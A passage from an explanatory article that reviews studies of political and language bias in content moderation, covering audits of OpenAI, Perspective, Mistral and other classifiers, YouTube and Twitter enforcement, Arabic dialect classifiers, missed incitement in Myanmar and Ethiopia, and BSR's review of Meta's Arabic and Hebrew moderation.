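The direction was consistent, but the gap between the parties was modest. The choice among the four party labels explained 2.4% of the variation in scores, while whether a sentence was about women or men explained 7.8%. The adjectives and templates explained the rest. The choice of noun also mattered. "Right-wing people" rank above "leftists" and "Democrats", so an auditor who compared those labels would have found the opposite bias. Similarly, "Blacks" rank 2nd and "African Americans" 19th.

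Rozado argues that the system mostly protected the groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He points out that the parties don't fit this explanation, since few people see Democrats as disadvantaged, and that the system did little to protect old, poor or less educated people.

Most definitions of hate speech cover only characteristics such as race, religion or sex, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that insulting a party doesn't qualify. On that view, the system should have given insults to both parties low scores, and its mistake was to flag too many insults to Democrats. The asymmetry would be no better for conservatives, who probably write most of those insults and so would lose more posts while also getting less protection from abuse.

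Rozado found similar results with other templates and with lists of between 26 and 820 adjectives, so the finding does not depend on one set of words. But it comes from artificial sentences and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Later audits mostly omitted political parties. *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit of commercial moderation services, compared scores for minority and majority groups, and OpenAI's service looked the least biased of those tested. In their audit, Wang and Song tested the newer models on sentences about seven groups, none of them political.

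### The same insults in seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) included political groups in its tests of seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most then incited hostility or violence. There were 7,668 hateful sentences about each group and more than 1.3 million sentences in total, including positive and neutral ones.

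The systems differed greatly in how severely they scored the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. Attacks on people's sexual orientation, gender or race received the highest and least varied scores. Attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.822, compared with 0.557 for attacks on ideological groups, a category that includes liberals, conservatives, Marxists and Nazis.

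The wording of the prompt does not explain the disagreement between language models. When Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each model gave nearly the same answers with every prompt, but the standards differed from model to model.

The paper gives scores from six of the systems for attacks on both "woke people" and "Christians":

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
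| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

All six scored attacks on Christians higher than attacks on woke people. These groups don't fairly represent the right and the left, because hate speech rules commonly protect religion and rarely protect wokeness, and plenty of Christians are on the left. The scores therefore don't show that every system favours the right, which would be the reverse of Rozado's result. The size of the gap is more informative. It is about 15 times as large in OpenAI's service as in Mistral's, so a website that changed supplier could change how well it protects one group relative to another without changing its own rules.

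Because an average score does not show how many sentences a system would flag, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which each system switches from "not hateful" to "hateful". OpenAI's service switched at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63 for every group. For the general language models, the switching point varied by group. Mistral Large, for example, began to flag attacks on Christians and woke people at around 0.4 but attacks on Asians at around 0.5.

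The positive sentences tested for false positives. Mistral's service averaged above 0.99 on sentences praising white nationalists or members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03 or less. For praise of "alt-right members", scores ranged from 0.957 for Mistral's service to zero for GPT-4o. Mistral's service also averaged more than 0.1 on praise of Republicans. This is weak evidence of political bias, because its average for all positive sentences without slurs was around 0.1, and it gave similarly high scores to praise of blind people and white-collar workers.

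Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives were among the 125 groups, but the paper does not discuss how the scores for the two parties or ideologies compare. Its sentences would also be an awkward test of partisan bias, because phrases such as "need to go back to where they came from" make sense as attacks on immigrants but are odd things to say about Republicans. Without human labels, it is also impossible to tell which system is right when they disagree. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the two researchers have begun comparing the scores with people's judgments.

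Rozado's result is therefore decent evidence that one system in early 2023 treated insults to left-wing voters and politicians more harshly than insults to right-wing ones. We can infer little from it about current models, and the variation between systems in 2025 is a good reason not to generalise from any one of them.

### Comments under political videos

The YouTube study by Jiang and colleagues looked at speakers rather than targets and found a large raw gap. Over about five months in 2018, 4.20% of the comments under right-leaning videos disappeared, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones. After the researchers matched comments on their vocabulary and on the videos' popularity, extremeness and accuracy, the estimates were 2.52% and 2.51%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points.

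The matched comparisons also suggest where the raw gap came from. Comments were more likely to disappear under videos that fact-checkers had judged false than under true ones (3.32% vs. 1.17%), and under videos from strongly partisan channels than under those from more central ones (3.57% vs. 2.36%). The right-leaning videos in the sample were more often false, and more of the strongly partisan channels were on the right.

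A conservative could reasonably object to matching on extremeness. Commenting under a strongly partisan video breaks no rule. If YouTube removed harmless comments more readily under such videos, right-wing audiences would lose more of them, and researchers who match on extremeness would count that loss as justified. Jiang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. That may justify removing the videos, but it is a weaker reason for removing the comments under them.

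The controls for language were also crude. The researchers recorded whether each comment contained words from eight categories, one of which combined ordinary swearing with racial slurs. A threat in polite language would look harmless. A different word list gave much the same result, but it would miss polite threats too.

Other checks gave more mixed results than the nearly identical rates suggest. The finding held in simulations where commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, provided both sides did so equally often. But when the researchers excluded videos near the political centre, they found significant gaps, some against the left and some against the right, depending on the cut-off. Changing the definition of an extreme channel produced a gap of 0.37 percentage points. The researchers call its practical impact minimal, but it is about a ninth of the overall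 removal rate. The study does not consistently support the claim that YouTube was biased against conservatives, and it cannot rule out a modest bias in either direction.

Repeating it would require collecting the same comments twice, before and after moderation. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) analysed comments posted around the US presidential debate of September 2024 but retrieved them about a month later, so its data lacked any comments that YouTube or a channel's owner had removed by then.

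### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues found a larger gap on Twitter (now X) in a 2024 *Nature* paper. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

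The researchers then asked whether the two groups had behaved differently before the election. They took 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Because many conservatives regard fact-checkers as biased, the researchers also collected ratings from ordinary people. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, this panel had 970 people, balanced between Republicans and Democrats.

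Based on the panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. The Trump group still shared more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republican panelists' ratings. The panel trusted some right-wing outlets relatively highly, including the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail*, so it was not simply marking outlets down for being right-wing.

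A rule that ignores politics can therefore punish one side more, just as a shared threshold removed more Green posts than Blue ones. Suspending people for linking to unreliable sites would have led Twitter to suspend more Trump supporters, even without knowing whom anyone supported.

This shows that the Twitter gap could have arisen without bias, but not that it did, because the researchers did not know why Twitter had suspended each account. The nine months included the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, and Twitter may have suspended some users for incitement or for running fake accounts. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart whose caption describes political orientation as "not a unique predictor" of suspension, which fits an explanation without bias. But politics and link-sharing are so closely correlated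 that their effects are hard to separate statistically. The press release acknowledges that the analysis does not rule out bias, but also says that people should not attribute the gap to bias, which goes further than the evidence.

Rating whole sites can also mislead, because an untrustworthy site sometimes publishes a true story and a user may link to a false one to mock it. People may also distrust a site simply because they have never heard of it. The Republican ratings answer the objection that left-wing judges defined misinformation, but they don't show whether misinformation was the right thing to punish. If the people who write a platform's rules had focused more on some other bad behaviour that is more common among Biden supporters, the gap might have been smaller or reversed.

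David Rand, one of the researchers, said that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often. He cautioned that people who post election hashtags do not represent all Americans and that the study covers only one period. Reason suggests that the timing mattered. Trump supporters had an obvious motive to share claims of a stolen election in 2020, while Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious explanations of their defeat in 2016.

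Other data suggest that the difference in sharing extends beyond that sample. The researchers found similar patterns in seven more datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, X's system for letting users add corrections to posts. A post counted as misleading only if a diverse group of users agreed that it was, and 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones met that test. This is evidence about what people share, because a note leaves the post online.

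The size of the difference varies by country. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, an analysis of 3.4 million tweets by politicians from 2016 to 2022, describes a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. The left-right gaps in Germany and the UK were smaller and roughly constant. If ordinary users resemble their politicians in this respect, the same neutral rule would produce a smaller gap in suspensions in those countries.

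### When the measure of behaviour is poor

Researchers can attribute unequal enforcement to unequal behaviour only if they can measure the behaviour. To measure rudeness and abuse, they have often used Perspective's toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues counted 50 papers that relied on it to study online discussion. They also report a test in which Gervais and colleagues compared the scores with human coders' judgments of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress. The F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold tested.

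F1 combines precision with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the tool finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect tool has an F1 score of 1. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.33 means that two-thirds of the tweets the tool flags are civil and that it misses two-thirds of the uncivil ones. The match is poor partly because Perspective was built to find comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, which is not the same as finding political incivility.

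Errors on this scale can make two equally uncivil parties appear to differ. Suppose Greens and Blues in a parliament each write 10,000 tweets, of which 1,000 are uncivil, and the tool correctly flags 330 of each party's uncivil tweets. Greens tweet more about violent crime, so the tool also wrongly flags 870 of their civil tweets but only 470 of the Blues'. In total, it flags 1,200 Green tweets and 800 Blue ones, with an overall F1 of 0.33. A researcher using these flags would report that Greens are 50% more uncivil than Blues.

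The tool can also understate a real gap. Suppose it wrongly flags about 7.4% of each party's civil tweets and correctly flags 33% of the uncivil ones. If 10% of Blue tweets and 20% of Green tweets are uncivil, it flags about 10% of Blue tweets and 12.6% of Green tweets. Green's rate of uncivil tweets is twice Blue's, but its flagged rate is only about a quarter higher.

Comparisons over time are also harder because Google sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A party could therefore seem to become more polite between two elections only because the tool had changed. Published findings about either party's incivility may still be right, but a gap in toxicity scores is weak evidence of a real difference until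 people have labelled a sample of tweets from both parties and checked the tool's errors on each.

### ChatGPT's warnings about donation links

In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, which collects donations for Republicans, might be unsafe. It gave no such warning about ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*.

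The outcome was asymmetric, and it could have cost Republican candidates money. But the warning could have had very different causes. An employee might have put WinRed on a list of unsafe sites. A classifier might have learned to flag features of its web addresses that also appear in scams. Political opponents might have reported the site as spam, or the safety check might have lacked information about WinRed and treated unfamiliar sites as risky. Only the first explanation requires that someone at OpenAI intended to hurt Republicans.

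Rozado could average over thousands of sentences in which only the group's name changed, whereas WinRed and ActBlue are just two websites that differ in their addresses, software and history as well as their politics. Testing other Republican and Democratic sites, along with unfamiliar nonpolitical sites, would narrow the possible explanations. OpenAI's records of what triggered the warning could settle the question much faster.

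## Why do classifiers make different errors in different languages and dialects?

Nearly all the audits of left-right bias tested English, the language for which developers build most moderation filters. The same filters often do worse in other languages, and can flag harmless posts in one language while missing threats in another. The causes range from a model's training text to the threshold a platform sets, and some are much easier to fix than others.

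### How the errors arise

Developers usually train a classifier first on a huge amount of unlabelled text, so it learns the language, and then on a much smaller set of labelled posts, so it learns the moderation rule. Many languages are short of both kinds of data. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by Meta researchers, gives the number of documents per language in a large public collection of web text. German has about 428 million, Arabic 58 million and Hebrew 14 million. Amharic, one of the main languages of Ethiopia, has about 280,000.

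Developers often rely on transfer from English. They take a model trained on text in many languages, train it to apply the rule using English examples, and hope that it also works in other languages. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) tested several guard models on five English safety tests and on Arabic translations of them. The table gives average F1 scores for some of these models, including the researchers' own.

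| Guard model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| WildGuard | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| FanarGuard (2 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.79 | 0.83 |

MD-Judge probably missed most of the harmful Arabic text, since a model that flagged everything would score 0.33 even if only one item in five were harmful. But the gap nearly disappears in FanarGuard and reverses in PolyGuard, both of which were trained on Arabic data, so it isn't inherent to Arabic.

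Another option is to translate each post into English and classify the translation. *Translate, then Detect* compared this with classifying the original text, measuring how well each approach ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the original-language classifier had been trained on a different kind of data from the test posts, but in only three of seven when it had been trained on the same kind. Translation also tended to help less in languages with little available text, where help is most needed.

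*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can change a text's meaning, especially when the author writes in dialect or mixes languages. Because some chatbots refuse to translate abuse, Fatehkia and colleagues used Google Translate to make FanarGuard's Arabic training data. Reviewers gave a sample of over 200 translations an average score of 4.49 out of 5, although one had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion".

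Errors can also arise before the model reads a text, when software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list. Common English words usually stay whole, while words in scripts that the list covers less well may break into many small pieces. Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, compared two ways of writing the same content and counted 2.1 to 2.35 tokens per word in one and 6.7 to 6.9 in the other. A classifier limited to 160 tokens would read about 70 words of the first version but only about 24 of the second, so it might miss a threat at the end.

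*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that how well text is split into tokens explains a substantial share of the differences in performance between languages. But a high token count alone doesn't prove that a classifier makes more mistakes. Researchers have to test that separately, as *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026) notes in its work on Indian languages.

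A word's meaning can also vary between countries that share a language. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, gives the harmless example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Insults vary in the same way, so a model that learned how offensive a word is in one country may misjudge it in another.

### One threshold for every language

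A model may rank posts well within each language even if the same score means different things in different languages. Hartmann and colleagues note that a Perspective score does not measure how common or severe toxicity is, or how many people would call the text toxic. Google scaled the scores on an artificial dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and nothing guarantees that a score of 0.7 means the same in German as in Italian.

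Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.70. In the language its engineers tested, this removes 1% of permitted posts and 80% of violations. The model ranks posts equally well in two other languages, but its scores are 0.20 too high in one and 0.20 too low in the other. In the first, the threshold works like 0.50 would in the tested language, removing 4% of permitted posts and 92% of violations. In the second, it works like 0.90, removing 0.2% of permitted posts and 50% of violations.

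| | Language tested | Scores 0.20 too high | Scores 0.20 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 8% | 50% |

The platform applies the same score threshold to everyone. But it removes permitted posts in the high-scoring language at 20 times the rate it does in the low-scoring language, where it leaves up half of all violations.

Separate thresholds of 0.90 and 0.50 would remove the difference. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation project covering 1,600 languages, makes this kind of correction when checking whether translation has added toxicity. The team measured the classifier's usual score on professionally written harmless sentences in each language, corrected for it, and set thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless translations. For language pairs without their own threshold, they used a global one.

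Setting thresholds this way avoids the problem in the earlier Greens and Blues example, where equal precision produced very unequal false positive rates. But equal rates on bland, professionally written sentences may not carry over to angry political posts, and no threshold can make up for a model that can't process the slang correctly.

### Perspective and German

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective gave unusually high scores to German text. The researchers scored about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 elsewhere.

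To test whether German speakers are simply ruder on Twitter, the researchers machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference between the original's score and the translation's was 0.085. Since translation might soften insults in any language, they repeated the test with Italian tweets and found a median difference close to zero.

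A gap of 0.085 has a large effect when few tweets score near the threshold. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more tweets if it scored the German originals than if it scored their English translations. Across the thresholds tested, the median excess in removals was about 430%.

These removal figures are less certain than the gap itself. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites evidence that machine translation from Brazilian Portuguese into English can lower toxicity scores, particularly for highly toxic comments. The 0.7 threshold picks out such comments, while the median difference for Italian mostly reflects mild ones, so some of the tenfold difference could come from the translation. Nobody labelled the tweets, so the study could not measure how many of the extra removals would have been mistakes.

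The evidence that Perspective overrated the toxicity of German text is much stronger. German still scored higher than English when the researchers translated Italian tweets into both languages. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, though encyclopedia articles contain few insults in any language. A few exact scores made up more than 10% of all the German results, which looks like a technical fault.

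The researchers ruled out letters such as ä and ö as the cause and found no words that explained the pattern, but they could not inspect the model. A general shortage of German text is unlikely to be the cause, because the web collection in *Translate, then Detect* has about twice as many German documents as Italian ones.

### Arabic as one language and many

More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic. They share Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing, but much of their online conversation is in dialects with different vocabulary and grammar. Some write Arabizi, which spells Arabic with Latin letters and numbers, or switch between Arabic and French within a sentence. A single error rate for "Arabic" can hide large differences in how well a classifier handles each of these forms.

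For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators to write and label 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. MARBERTv2 performed best of the seven models they tested. It had been pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets before the researchers trained it on 70% of the prompts. The table shows its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, for separating safe from unsafe prompts and for identifying the type of harm.

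| Variety | Prompts in the dataset | Safe or unsafe | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard | 11,619 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Moroccan prompts made up about a tenth of the test but accounted for roughly 60 of the model's 143 mistakes in classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. The dataset has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian ones, so a shortage of labeled examples doesn't explain the difference. Zaghouani and colleagues suspect that the first stage of the models' training included too little North African Arabic. Giving MARBERTv2 the dialect of each prompt made almost no difference to the safe-or-unsafe score and improved the other score only slightly.

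For Palestinian Arabic, the model was very good at recognising unsafe prompts but worse at identifying the type of harm. Confusing one type with another matters if a platform punishes threats more severely than insults. The comparison between dialects is rough because the mix of harms differs between them and some combinations of dialect and harm have few or no examples. The Syrian team also handled the Palestinian prompts. People wrote all the prompts for the dataset, and none of its seven harm categories is specifically political.

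*A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (Assoudi, 2025) also found that commercial services had weaknesses in moderating Moroccan Arabic, or Darija. Assoudi has an interest in the result, as the founder of Typica.ai, which makes one of the four systems tested. Typica.ai's model classified 83% of 630 comments correctly, while OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services and Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, each classified about 65% correctly.

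The three general systems were about equally accurate but made very different mistakes. OpenAI's and Mistral's services caught about 47% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless ones. Claude caught 94% of toxic comments, but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 65% of harmless ones. A Moroccan user would be much freer to speak but much less protected from abuse under OpenAI's or Mistral's service than under Claude.

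The company's lead is probably exaggerated. It supplied some of the test labels and expanded the dataset to include more of the indirect insults that its model was designed to catch. Assoudi also removed comments written mostly in Latin letters, so the test barely covers Arabizi. The contrast between Claude and the other two services is more credible, because none of the three helped label the data.

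Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found a similar contrast in a newer model. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not. Bazaid and Zubiaga then compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with AraBERT and MARBERT, two smaller models they had trained on some of the comments. On the three dialects together, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 and AraBERT 0.771.

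Despite these similar scores, the models had opposite weaknesses. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false positives, depending on the test set. The smaller models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist and both smaller models classified correctly. Thirty-five gave religious or modesty advice, such as a reminder that Muslim women must wear the hijab, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. All three annotators had agreed that 23 of the 35 advice comments were not sexist. The smaller models more often missed sexism without obvious insults, including a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise children.

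GPT-5.6 Terra made these mistakes even though its prompt included the definition the annotators used. The annotators disagreed with each other on 34% of the comments, so some of the errors counted in the study reflect split votes.

The researchers also tested four language models designed for Arabic, and prompted all five models in both English and Arabic. The English prompt worked better in 34 of 40 settings, by an average of 0.04 across all 40, even though every comment was in Arabic. Four of the six exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Terra, and the differences in those four were tiny. Models designed for Arabic may still follow instructions better in English, so a company cannot assume that translating its rules will improve moderation.

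All five language models did worst on Egyptian Arabic, and the cause is unclear. The gaps ranged from 0.07 to 0.17, and the different mix of sexist and disputed comments explained at most 0.027 of that. How strongly the comments departed from Modern Standard Arabic did not explain the rest. The Egyptian annotators may have judged sexism differently, but each dialect had its own annotators, so the study cannot separate the effect of the annotators from that of the dialect.

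In *ArabicDialectSafety*, by contrast, the best model named harms most accurately in Egyptian and least accurately in Moroccan, while GPT-5.6 Terra detected sexism best in Moroccan. Results in these studies depend on the model, the rule and the people who label the comments, so they don't support a fixed ranking of dialects by difficulty.

Elswah's research for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, suggests that companies' working practices add to the problem. She interviewed 14 people, including moderators and current and former staff of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X, and surveyed 111 users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Moderators at Meta and TikTok said they received posts from any Arab country, regardless of which dialect they spoke themselves. Researchers who work on Arabic language software said companies also used annotators who did not speak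 North African dialects. An annotator's misunderstanding can therefore enter the training data, and a moderator can repeat it when reviewing the model's decision.

Users also told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People say the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist material. Nobody tested the users' claim systematically. In the survey, 41% said a platform had removed or restricted their content, and they most often chose politics as the explanation. The survey was small and mostly reached young women, so it is better evidence of distrust than of how often platforms make mistakes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) has also studied moderation in Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which likewise lack training data.

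### Missed incitement in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Where platforms lack tools and staff, the greater danger may be the posts they leave up. From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, but they called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence.

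Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts in early 2015. Its journalists found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site. One post called for killing all "kalars", a slur for Muslims. Facebook's translation tool translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", so a classifier that relied on this translation would have missed the call to kill.

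Facebook also removed harmless posts, because the slur "kalar" forms part of many harmless Burmese words. The company admitted in 2017 that it had struggled to remove only the hostile uses. Many people in Myanmar also typed with Zawgyi, a system that stores Burmese letters differently from the international standard, Unicode. A classifier trained on text in one system might not recognise the same sentence in the other.

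Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough in Myanmar, and it hired more Burmese speakers. It said that in the third quarter of that year it found 63% of the hate speech it removed there before users reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This is evidence that its detection tools improved, but it doesn't show how much hate speech they still missed.

Similar gaps remained in Ethiopia in 2020, when war broke out in the Tigray region. Facebook had no hate speech classifier that year for Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages, according to a 2021 Reuters report on internal documents. The company said it had since introduced such tools. In a lawsuit in Kenya, Abrham Meareg alleges that Facebook failed to act when he reported posts vilifying his father, a Tigrayan professor killed by attackers in November 2021. Kenya's High Court ruled in 2025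 that it could hear the case, but that ruling did not establish that the allegations are true.

We don't know the false negative rate in either country, because nobody outside the company could check a random sample of posts. But when no classifier exists for a language, the platform has to rely on people to report and review posts, and in Myanmar it had very few reviewers who could read them.

### When a language gap becomes a political one

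The inflated German scores do not in themselves favour a political side. Supporters and opponents of vaccination both wrote in German, and nothing in the study suggests that Perspective inflated one camp's scores more than the other's. The inflation can still mislead people who compare countries. Nogara and colleagues mention an earlier study in which German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory appeared more toxic than English ones, and Perspective's error could account for some or all of that difference.

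Uneven moderation across languages has political consequences when people's language closely matches their political side, as it does for many Palestinians and Israelis. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) notes that the Arabic posts Facebook allegedly deleted during the Palestinian-Israeli conflict mostly supported the Palestinian side. In 2021, Meta had no Hebrew classifier comparable to its Arabic one, which made its treatment of the two sides less equal.

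Missed violations can have political consequences too. In Myanmar, weak moderation of Burmese gave members of the majority more freedom to abuse the Rohingya. Counting only wrongful removals would have missed the harm to them and made Burmese speakers look well treated.

Errors can also depend on the opinion a comment expresses, even within a single language. If a platform removed every comment that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled sexist, people who give religious advice about modesty would probably lose more harmless comments than people who argue against that advice. Both groups write in Arabic, so better coverage of the language might not remove the asymmetry. Some critics would reply that such advice is sexist, which would make this a dispute about what the rule should prohibit.

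Attempts to fix a language gap can involve political choices too. Fatehkia and colleagues gave their filter, FanarGuard, a separate score for how well a chatbot's answer fits Arab cultural norms, including on gender roles, religious insult and geopolitics. They chose not to model differences between Arab communities. Annotators of the test answers agreed only moderately, partly because some topics were inherently debatable. An operator who blocked every low-scoring answer would block some views that many Arabs hold, even if the filter understood Arabic perfectly.

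## What did the review of Arabic and Hebrew posts from May 2021 find?

In 2021 and 2022, the consultancy BSR examined Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew. Unlike most of the audits described so far, it had access to the company's staff and internal data. It found that Meta had made mistakes that harmed both Palestinians and Israelis, with more wrongful removals in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew. BSR published no error rates, so the size of either gap remains unknown.

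### The conflict and the request for a review

In the spring of 2021, Palestinians protested against the eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. During Ramadan, Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. On 10 May the armed wing of Hamas, the Al-Qassam Brigades, gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw from both places. After the deadline passed, armed groups in Gaza fired rockets at Jerusalem, and 11 days of fighting followed.

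Al Jazeera reported the ultimatum on Facebook, and a user in Egypt shared the report, adding only the word "Ooh". According to the Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* (2021), an Arabic-speaking moderator removed the shared post for breaking the dangerous organisations policy. When the user appealed, a routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic, had to use a machine translation, and upheld the removal. The user could not post for three days or broadcast live video for 30, while Al Jazeera's original stayed up.

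Facebook restored the post only after the Board took up the case. The company could not explain either reviewer's decision because it does not require moderators to record their reasons.

The Board had also received complaints that Facebook removed Palestinian and Arabic posts too readily while tolerating threats against Arabs in Israel. Other critics accused the company of leaving up incitement against Israeli civilians. The Board therefore recommended that an organisation with no ties to either side examine whether Facebook's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew, including its automated moderation, was biased.

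Meta hired BSR, which worked on the review from September 2021 to April 2022. Meta (2022) describes it as a rapid exercise, chosen over a full human rights impact assessment so that work could start sooner. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also analysed data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel and Palestine, and looked at individual removals and account restrictions. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results on 22 September in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

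### Errors in both directions

BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, but its evidence for the four findings varied.

| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Over-enforcement | Greater per user, according to Meta's data | Present in individual cases |
| Under-enforcement | Present in the data and individual cases | Greater, according to internal documents and interviews |

Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating Arabic content at significantly higher rates than Hebrew content. Proactive detection means finding a post before a user reports it. A higher rate is not in itself evidence of mistakes, since the systems are meant to find real threats early.

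The evidence on missed violations is weaker than the evidence on wrongful removals. Meta had no specific measure of missed violations, so BSR had to rely on documents and employees' accounts. The Arabic posts that Meta missed included incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. People outside Meta told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used Meta's WhatsApp service to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on Israeli journalists.

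Organisations that monitor antisemitism had recorded clearly antisemitic posts that Meta failed to remove, though BSR could not verify their data. Meta did not record the groups that hate speech targeted, so it could not say whether antisemitic posts had become more common that May.

### What the comparison leaves open

BSR adjusted its comparison of wrongful removals for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine. But wrongful removals per user depend on how much people post as well as on the false positive rate. Suppose each Green writes 30 permitted posts during a conflict and each Blue writes 10. If the platform wrongly removes 1% of each group's permitted posts, it removes 0.3 posts per Green and 0.1 per Blue. The Greens lose three times as many permitted posts per person, even though the false positive rate is the same for both groups.

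The finding therefore shows that Arabic speakers lost more harmless posts on average, which is a burden whatever the cause. It doesn't show how much more likely Meta was to misjudge an Arabic post than a Hebrew one. BSR also says it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Meta estimated how common violations were in whole language markets, such as Arabic, but not in individual countries, so BSR said there was no established ground truth for what enforcement rates should have been in Israel and Palestine.

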